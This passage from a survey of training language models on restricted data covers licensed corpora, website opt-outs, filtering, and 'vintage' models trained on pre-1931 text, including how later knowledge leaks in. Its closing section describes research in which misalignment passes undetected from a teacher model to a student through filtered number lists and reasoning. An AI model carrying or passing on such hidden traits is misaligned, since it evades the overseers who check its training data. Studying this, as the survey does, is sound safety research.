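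Qwen3 8B is far ahead on exams and programming, but it trained on 36 times as many tokens as Comma-1T. On HellaSwag, it scores no better than MPT, which trained on one trillion tokens. More training on ordinary web text evidently does little to raise HellaSwag scores beyond that level, so Comma's small number of training tokens is unlikely to be the only reason for its low score.

The best models of December 2026 are much further ahead. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Comma-2T solves fewer than half of a set of short programming exercises with ten attempts at each. Licences account for an unknown part of this gap, because the leading models also have far more compute and extensive post-training. Developers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations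 for Comma-2T. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly 5 × 10²⁶ for frontier pretraining, about 6,000 times as much. Comma shows that openly licensed text can produce a model of roughly 2023 quality, but nobody has trained a model on such text with frontier levels of compute, so we don't know how capable it would be.

### How much instruction data contributes

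MixtureVitae seems at first to close much of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on their corpus and on several others, with the same design and settings. In the longest runs in this comparison, each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. MixtureVitae clearly beat both Common Corpus and the Common Pile's training mix on the average of ten general tests, and by the end it had caught up with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Two other filtered web corpora, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, had the highest averages.

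The familiar weakness remained. On HellaSwag, PIQA and two similar tests, MixtureVitae was about level with the Common Pile, and both were behind the ordinary web corpora. Its advantage lay in mathematics and programming, as these percentages show for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words, and the two programming tests:

| Training corpus | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
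| MixtureVitae | 53 | 32 | 38 |
| Common Pile (training mix) | 6 | 13 | 22 |
| Common Corpus | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| DCLM | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The paper says that no rival shows meaningful coding ability and that all of them score 0% on MBPP, but in its own results the Common Pile scores 22%.

To find the source of the gain, the team trained again for 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. The full corpus gave 47% on GSM8K and 34% on MBPP. Removing the web text lowered these scores to 41% and 33%, while removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data lowered them to 3% and 14%. Almost the entire gain in arithmetic and more than half of the programming score therefore depended on the latter data, much of which was generated by other language models.

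The experiment cannot isolate the effect of model-written text, because the team also removed exercises written by people. These include the official training questions for GSM8K, which resemble the test questions without duplicating them. The team searched for leaked test questions, and scores stayed high after it removed the overlapping ones. But training on thousands of school arithmetic problems still gives a model an obvious advantage over one trained only on web pages.

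Nguyen and colleagues conclude that strictly permissive human text is probably insufficient for advanced reasoning. Their results suggest a broader explanation, because models trained on the unlicensed web corpora did just as badly on arithmetic. Most of these corpora lacked worked exercises. To measure the effect of licensing separately, researchers would have to add the same exercises to DCLM or FineWeb-Edu and repeat the comparison. The gain from the exercises may also depend indirectly on unlicensed text, since the models that wrote many of them could have learned from it.

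### Leaving out websites that object

A narrower restriction allows a cleaner measurement. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages they may visit, and some now use it to turn away AI companies. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, asked what developers lose by respecting these refusals. They call the loss the data compliance gap and define it in words. As a formula, it is:

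**DCG(T) = S(D, T) − S(D′, T)**

D is the whole corpus, and D′ is what remains after removing pages from websites whose owners object. S(D, T) is the score on task T of a model trained on D, and S(D′, T) is the score of an otherwise identical model trained on D′. The gap is S(D, T) − S(D′, T), so a positive gap means that complying with the objections lowers performance. For a given corpus, the gap varies with the task, the size of the model and the length of training.

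In April 2025 the team reported results for models with 1.5 billion parameters. It started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every website that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. After 100 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge, and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. The compliant model's 0.3-point lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it happened to score 5.3 points higher. Without that test, the full-corpus model leads by about 0.3 points, so the difference is close to zero either way.

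The team then removed a further 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the tokens, and the average was still 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the same material. About 0.35% of documents in the full corpus shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article, and 0.27% still did after the opt-outs. The filter removed the newspaper's own pages, but three quarters of the matches remained on other websites, which shows that excluding documents can fail to exclude the information in them.

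Compliance had some effect on what the models knew. The compliant model did worse than the non-compliant one on facts from tables and lists and on false statements designed to mislead. It also reproduced less *New York Times* text word for word and answered slightly fewer factual questions about the articles (27.5% against 28.9%).

The loss was clearer in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from major medical websites that had opted out. Adding those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research abstracts, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are modest, and some apparently irrelevant additions changed scores by about a point. When a model trained on only 100 billion tokens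 in total, adding the medical pages made no consistent difference.

These results are weak evidence of what a full licence rule would do. A website that doesn't block crawlers has not given its text an open licence, so most of the "compliant" corpus would fail the Common Pile's test. A licence rule may not cause the same medical loss, because open licences are common in biomedical research and the Common Pile contains millions of biomedical papers. Such a rule would probably remove more general web text and fewer biomedical papers than these opt-outs do.

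### Licence filtering in fine-tuning

Developers can also apply a licence rule when they fine-tune an existing model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on performance in one medical task. The model reads the report of a randomised trial and decides whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Li registered the comparison as a secondary analysis in October 2026, before the model fine-tuned only on licensed articles had made any test predictions, so Li could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing that model's results.

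Of the 2,657 training articles, 1,431 had a sufficiently permissive licence. The model fine-tuned on all 2,657 answered 94.1% of 1,218 test questions correctly. The same configuration fine-tuned on only the 1,431 was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1 points. It gave about 15 more wrong answers, an increase of roughly a fifth.

The licensed set was also 46% smaller, and Li did not test a random sample of the same size (1,431 articles) from the full set. The model may have done worse simply because it had fewer examples. The study also does not measure how licensed pretraining affects capability, because both versions started from Qwen3-4B-Base, whose makers have not published its pretraining text. Each version could draw on whatever medical knowledge that text contained.

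### Three causes of loss

A restricted corpus can produce a weaker model because it has fewer tokens, covers different subjects, or contains lower-quality text. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer short of tokens can repeat text or collect more, one with too little everyday writing has to find writers willing to license it, and one with badly scanned books needs better scanning software.

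In the small-model experiments, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a shortage of text can't explain why KL3M did so much worse than FineWeb. KL3M's subject mix is a better explanation for its HellaSwag score of 29.9%, since court records and company reports rarely describe someone washing a dog or repairing a bicycle. The same explanation fits Comma, which is strong on science and programming and weak on everyday life.

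Data quality has its own effect. OSCAR and FineWeb are both unlicensed web corpora, but FineWeb is much more carefully filtered, and models trained on it scored three points higher, a gap almost as large as the one between FineWeb and the Common Pile. Quality is hard to separate from subject, though. A patent may be accurate and carefully written but too repetitive to teach a model much about ordinary language.

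A larger pool of text also allows stricter quality filtering. DCLM discarded about 99% of Common Crawl and still had 3.8 trillion tokens. The Common Pile's collected text comes to roughly 1.9 trillion tokens at four bytes each, so equally strict filtering would leave only 19 billion. A developer limited to openly licensed text therefore has to keep documents that a developer using the whole web could discard. As a result, a licence rule can lower the quality of the training data even if the average openly licensed page is no worse than the average web page.

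The supply of open text is growing. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that 3.8 terabytes of the Common Pile, about half of it, dates from 2020 or later. Most of that growth will improve models' everyday knowledge only if people start to openly license more than research papers and code.

### Reading the same text again

When developers run out of new text, they can train on the same text more than once. Later passes teach the model less because it already predicts much of the text correctly, and after many passes it may memorise particular documents instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Mohri and colleagues cite a study by Muennighoff and others that found diminishing returns after about four passes. The returns shrink gradually, so a fifth pass can still help.

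For an example with numbers, take a model with 70 billion parameters and the filtered Common Pile, which has about 460 billion tokens. A widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter:

- 70 billion × 20 = 1.4 trillion tokens
- 1.4 trillion ÷ 460 billion = about 3 passes

That is within the useful range. But developers now usually train for much longer than this rule recommends, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4:

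- 70 billion × 600 = 42 trillion tokens
- 42 trillion ÷ 460 billion = about 91 passes

Four passes over the filtered Common Pile would supply 1.84 trillion tokens. This is enough for a model with 92 billion parameters at the older ratio of tokens to parameters, which was standard in 2022, but for only about 3 billion parameters at the newer one. The dataset is therefore too small to train a big model in the current way.

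Comma-2T's training repeated some sources up to 16 times, but its average score was 2.7 points higher than Comma-1T's. It scored 7.4 points higher on MMLU and 7.7 higher on HumanEval, but 7 lower on ARC-Challenge. The two runs used different batch sizes and learning rates, so repetition may not explain all of these differences. Kandpal and colleagues expect that a mix designed for two trillion tokens would do better than one designed for one trillion and used twice.

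### Whether filtering still helps with enough compute

Repetition can also weaken the case for quality filtering. A developer with limited compute can train on only part of the web and should choose the best part. But if there is enough compute to train on more text than is available, the developer has to choose between repeating good pages many times and adding worse pages that the model has not seen. In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues reported that adding the worse pages can give better results, and that it can even be best not to filter at all.

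The researchers drew random samples from Common Crawl, starting with one of 670 million tokens, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept pages with enough common English words, which contained about half of the tokens. The strictest, the full procedure behind DCLM, kept 2.1%. The researchers then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and recorded the best result from each version, regardless of compute. They judged the models mainly by how well they predicted separate collections of cleaner text.

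For a model with 15 million parameters, filtering helped throughout training. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered ones after enough training. The team then added junk text to the sample. Random letters did little harm to large models, and documents with their words shuffled eventually improved them, presumably because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France".

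A simplified mathematical analysis in the paper gives a possible reason. When a model has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not, the useless ones worsen its predictions only if it lacks the capacity to learn them all, because they then compete with the useful ones. Large language models may have enough capacity to learn the patterns of bad text separately from those of good text.

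The compute needed before training without filtering becomes the better choice rises quickly with the amount of text. A model with one billion parameters reached this point after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, compared with three passes for two billion tokens and ten for ten billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and predict that the point would come near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the estimate of frontier training compute they cite, and the collection is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They also tested only one common type of model, without post-training. They still expect filtering to be important for developers who are short of compute.

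The experiments tested filters for language, repetition and quality. None selected text by licence, date or danger, so any conclusion about filters that do is an inference.

The implication for a licence rule is mostly unfavourable, because the rule rejects a good cookery book and a bad one alike if both are in copyright. In another simple model, Mohri and colleagues show that filtering improves an answer only if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. A copyright notice gives little indication of whether a page is correct, so there is no particular reason to expect a licence rule to meet that condition. As compute grows, a developer who can use everything may benefit from more of the excluded text, and the capability lost to the rule may increase.

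The finding also suggests that a developer with plenty of compute might lose less capability by relaxing the filters that removed about three quarters of the Common Pile than by training on the best sources 16 times. This would leave the licence rule intact and provide about four times as much text before any had to be repeated.

Date rules also shrink a corpus, and they remove knowledge of everything that happened after the cutoff. Filters for dangerous knowledge are meant to make the model worse at one subject, so a result about the best overall performance does not count against them. The experiment with scrambled words is more relevant to these filters, because it suggests that large models can learn from text that looks useless. If a filter misses a few garbled or fragmentary documents, a large model could learn more from them than the small models researchers usually test would.

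## Models trained only on old text

Vintage models, which are trained only on text up to a chosen date, are a good test of whether a simple rule for selecting training text can keep a large and varied body of knowledge out of a model. Researchers can also check the result safely, because they can ask about harmless facts, such as who was president in 1936, rather than how to make a weapon.

### What vintage models are for

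In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed several uses for such models besides tests of forecasting and invention. People could converse with a model trained on text up to 1700, although its answers would mostly reflect those who left diaries and letters. Researchers could also measure the originality of a work such as special relativity or one of Shakespeare's plays by training a model on everything written before it and calculating how improbable the new text is under that model. A corpus could also combine Chinese and European books that no scholar of the time could have read together.

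The main obstacles are data and money. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost over $200 million to train. Much of the most useful text, such as scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias, existed decades ago. The main gaps in older text are casual writing and practical knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how engineers worked in 1800.

Evans suggests making up the shortage of old text with paraphrases of old documents. A weaker model trained on the same old text would have to write them, because a modern model's paraphrases might include modern knowledge. To save money, developers could train a model on text in date order and save a copy of it at each cutoff. They could also train one model on text from all periods, label every document with its date, and prompt the model for a particular year. Evans does not count this as a true vintage model,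 because later knowledge could still affect its answers.

### How talkie's makers built it

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released it in April 2026 and describe it in their report, *Introducing talkie*. It was then the largest vintage model they knew of. By the usual estimate, its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of the figure for Comma-2T.

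The corpus contains books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team drew on existing collections, including the Internet Archive and the Common Pile. It chose a cutoff date that matches the US public domain, so the corpus also satisfies a licence rule in the United States. The corpus is mainly in English because people have to know the documents well to check the data, and the team members are native English speakers.

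Library dates alone were not enough to enforce the cutoff, so the team developed a classifier to find anachronisms. It uses runs of words (n-grams) to judge each document as a whole. A phrase such as "Second World War" would presumably count against a document. Such a classifier can easily miss a short modern footnote in a long old book, and the team admits that the filter was imperfect.

The team also had to teach the base model to hold a conversation. Ordinary instruction data would have taught it modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas of how a chatbot behaves. The team used three steps instead:

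1. It extracted questions and answers from old books with a regular structure and fine-tuned talkie on them. These included etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookery books, dictionaries and encyclopedias.
2. It generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, let talkie answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. Further training made the preferred answers more likely. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
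3. It fine-tuned talkie again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

The last two steps reintroduce modern influence. After reinforcement learning, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in listicles, the list format of many web articles. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage base models as judges in future.

Willison noted in April that talkie's weights have an open licence, and hoped the team would release the training text too. Without that text, outsiders can look for leaks only by testing the model.

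The team planned to release a larger model, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026, and estimated that it could expand the corpus to well over a trillion tokens. It is unclear whether the larger model has appeared. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still used the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie and described it as one of the largest models of its kind. In the study, 240 people predicted the moral judgements of either talkie, which reproduces many prejudices of its sources, or GPT-5.5. Afterwards, the talkie group's average moral rating of people of a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating barely changed.

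### Talkie and its modern twin

To measure how training on old text affects capability, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of compute. Talkie did worse on average in standard tests. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored lower on knowledge. Removing questions about things that nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

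The team suspects that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. The comparison rules out model size and compute as causes, but it cannot separate the effects of date, subject and text quality, because the two corpora differ in all three.

Talkie does better than its twin when the test consists of old text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. In one version of the test, a model's answer is whichever of several options it assigns the highest probability. On questions with a missing sentence or phrase, talkie's base model picked the authentic wording 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%.

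When the models had to write their own answers, talkie was far behind the best modern systems. Its conversational version scored 22.6 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. When asked to match the style of a given year, GPT-6 Astra wrote answers that read as 4 years too late on average, while talkie's read as nearly 13 years too late. One likely reason is that 1930 is only the date at which talkie's texts stop, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out. The corpus mixes many decades, and nothing in the training teaches the model to keep them apart.

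Someone who wants a plausible conversation with a person from the 1880s may therefore do better with a strong modern model that imitates the period, but that model is no use for testing forecasts.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn something that did not exist when its training texts were written. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models the HumanEval programming exercises, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise. The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than the modern ones, but improved slowly with more training compute.

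All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that moved each letter of a text five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that reverses it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small step, but talkie had seen no Python outside the prompt.

The team found evidence that later text had leaked into the training data, which contradicts its claim that vintage models are "contamination-free by construction". Still, talkie would not have learned Python from stray documents from the 1940s.

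### What poor scans cost

Every text in talkie's corpus began on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the scanned pages into text, often badly. In the team's example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4" and whole lines are unreadable.

Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared them at equal compute. Models trained on conventional OCR text had only 30% of the learning efficiency of those trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning by pattern matching raised this to about 70%. The report gives no formula for learning efficiency, so these figures are hard to convert into test scores, but the loss is clearly large. Some of talkie's deficit against its twin is therefore probably due to scanning rather than the age of the text.

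In scans of old print, jumbled or truncated text may be a worse problem than misread letters. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, and tried to correct 20 short passages from its scans by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. Kocur could not repair the other nine because the text-recognition software had interleaved two columns line by line or cut clauses short. Pattern matching cannot recover the order of such text.

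Modern AI models that read images are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these models tend to insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical documents.

### TypewriterLM and its stricter rule

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of post-training as well. Their 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, came out in June 2026. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and training went through it about 2.6 times. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

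The team removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details, and dropped books with poor OCR scores. It built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from the old corpus alone.

For fine-tuning, the team required every answer to come from an old passage. If V(p) is the set of words in a passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", then an answer y passes only if:

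**every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A**

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. Software discards answers that break the rule, with some allowance for inflected forms and scanning errors. For example, if a passage about steam engines contains the words "boiler", "heats" and "water", the answer "The boiler heats the water" passes. "The boiler is efficient" fails unless the passage also contains "efficient", even though people in 1913 used the word.

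The rule controls the words of the answers, but modern judgement still affected which questions and answers TypewriterLM learned from. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write questions for a much larger set of answers, and a language model judged which pairs were good enough to keep, leaving 287,860.

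The rule does not seem to have made TypewriterLM much worse at following instructions. On 376 prompts, the version trained on the small set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a vintage model fine-tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely. However, GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters, so TypewriterLM should have had an advantage.

Luo and colleagues also tested the base models on school science questions (ARC) and everyday scenes (HellaSwag). The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 25%.

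| Model | Dates of text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
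| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie needed 13 billion parameters to match the HellaSwag score of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion. The paper treats TypewriterLM's ARC-Challenge score as a sign of real reasoning ability because it is close to GPT-2 XL's, but both scores are only about three points above random guessing.

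Some vintage models score lower partly because standard benchmarks are written in modern prose. The team chose HellaSwag questions about activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Talkie's hardly changed, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

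Wrong dates are a common cause of temporal leakage. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks to the Harvard catalogue, which may date a periodical by the year the series began, so every later volume passes the date rule. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and a likely source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team found a matching passage in the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

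Some collections have no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on classical Chinese from before 1840, and initially dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The final corpus had very little text from after 1644 but still contained some twentieth-century material.

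For a second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books using their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Software then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors, modern scholars or publishers. Those names almost disappeared from the training file, but this showed only that the deletion rules had worked.

Liu therefore searched again for late text, using markers that the filter's rules had not used, and found more. Two old books contained notes from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic still had 2,741 comments by its 1924 editor. At least four whole books, about 0.05% of the corpus, also seemed too recent. An audit is much more informative if it uses different markers from the filter.

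Translations cause a similar problem. Kocur took transcribed literature from a Polish library that classifies each work by its original period, so modern translations of old works passed the filter. The corpus also included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Later text from this library makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus by size, depending on how many of the doubtful works are late.

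Kocur also searched the whole corpus for modern words and dates, but some matches came from old text. "Stalin" was a surname in a 1914 newspaper, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and OCR software had misread 1289 as 1989. After checking examples by hand, Kocur excluded 3,733 of 298,102 documents, including 418 duplicates. This reduced the number of documents containing "Hitler" from 331 to zero. The search would still miss modern text that contains no dates or modern vocabulary.

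Digitisation leaves modern traces in old text. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Modern language models can introduce later knowledge during post-training, even when they are supposed to prevent leaks. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to select "timeless" fine-tuning examples for a family of models with recent cutoffs. The instructions told gpt-5-nano to reject facts that could become outdated, and gave a statement about React 18, a web programming tool from 2022, as an example of an acceptable fact because it will always remain true. But a model whose training text stops in 2015 should not learn about React 18 at all, so the filter should instead test whether a fact is older than the cutoff.

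Yakura and colleagues add that prompts, search tools and safety components can also bring in later information. They therefore recommend testing the complete system that people use, not only its base model.

### Measuring leaks in a trained model

The simplest test for leaked later text is to ask the model about events after its cutoff date. When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and several of his laws. Its answer wrongly gave 1937 as the year he left office and dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. These errors suggest that only a few relevant documents had leaked into the training data. The text of the Talkie report attributes this answer to the earlier 7-billion-parameter version, while the caption names the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the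 division of Germany.

Individual questions can reveal a leak but cannot show how much has leaked, so researchers also measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They calculated the surprise in bits per byte (BPB):

**BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −ln(p) over the tokens of the description, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

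Suppose a description takes up 12 bytes and has three tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02:

- NLL = −ln(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02) = −ln(0.001) = 6.91
- BPB = 6.91 / (0.693 × 12) = 0.83

If the last token names something absent from the model's training data, the model might assign that token a probability of only 0.0002. The NLL then rises to 11.51 and the surprise to 1.38 bits per byte.

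The base version of TypewriterLM had an average surprise of 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's figure rose from 1.14 to about 1.6, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly level across the decades. In a separate test by talkie's makers on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*, surprise rose most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

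These averages show that most later knowledge is missing, but a few leaked facts would hardly affect them. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the relaxed criterion if it gave correct information that was not in the question, and the strict criterion if it also gave the correct year. The table shows the percentages of events that the models recalled.

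| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, conversational | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The low rates after the cutoff do not establish that the models saw no later text. TypewriterLM recalls few of the events that its corpus does cover, so it would probably also recall little of any later text it had read. The strict test found no leaks in talkie, although its makers know of several. In an earlier run of the same test, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, so results can vary between runs.

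Talkie's recall also rose sharply after post-training. It may simply have learned how to answer questions, but it could have picked up some facts from its conversations with Claude.

In tests from autumn 2026, Kocur compared surprise at words from before and after 1918 in matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the later words, while modern Polish models showed no such gap.

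Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided its surprise at the text by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The corresponding figure was about 1.0 for modern general-purpose models. But it was about 1.09 for a small model whose training collection included the history itself, so a rise does not prove that a model has never read about a period.

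Liu obtained clearer evidence by training two smaller models on almost the same text, but with later court records and other late books added to one corpus, which made it 2.7% larger. The addition reduced the rise from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ at the 1820s, the decade in which the added records start. The measure therefore detects a substantial body of later text but not small leaks. None of Liu's tests on Lüshi-1840 revealed the late notes and books that the audit had found in its corpus. The tests also placed the end of the model's knowledge nearer 1820 than 1840, because the court chronicles in the corpus stop there.

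Researchers can also mistake a lucky guess for a leak. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in the quarter containing a given date between 2000 and 2024. It scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random quarter of strong growth above a random quarter of weak growth. Pure guessing should give 0.5. A model whose training text stopped in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it could not have known.

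General associations with particular dates and periods can evidently raise the score without any leak. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a suspect model on the same questions as models whose training data cannot contain the answers. Six of the seven modern models they tested scored higher than such a comparison model.

One study tested membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. The scores mostly reflected the period and type of document. Exact searches were much more useful where the training corpus was open. A search of the corpus for OLMo-2, an openly documented model, found statements and minutes from the US central bank only up to 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

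## Model-written text, planted text and the checking of provenance

The claim about documents is the easiest of the five to establish, but it still depends on knowing where each text came from. Text written by a language model can carry traces of that model that no reader would notice. Outsiders can also plant text in sources that developers trust. A developer who keeps both out still has to convince others that it trained the model on the corpus it describes.

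### How a trait passes through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait. Their main experiment, published in July 2025, has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
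3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining lists.

The student then prefers owls far more often than the original model does, and more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Similar effects appeared with other animals and with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

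Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher became misaligned after training on insecure code, and its students became misaligned too, even when the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the students trained only on mathematical reasoning that reached the right answer and passed a check for misalignment.

The team tried to find the traits in the data by using language models as classifiers, by showing a model many examples in its prompt, and by reading examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably.

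The effect depended on a shared starting model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. The effect did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights, where d is small. On a given input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

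**s = η JᵀJd**

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The dot product of the two changes in weights measures whether they point the same way:

**d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0**

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for other reasons as well. The theorem covers one tiny step, so only experiments can show how strong the effect is after thousands of steps.

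### The dispute over when it happens

In mid-2026, two groups suspected that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A:

**W = W₀ + (α/r) BA**

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its scale.

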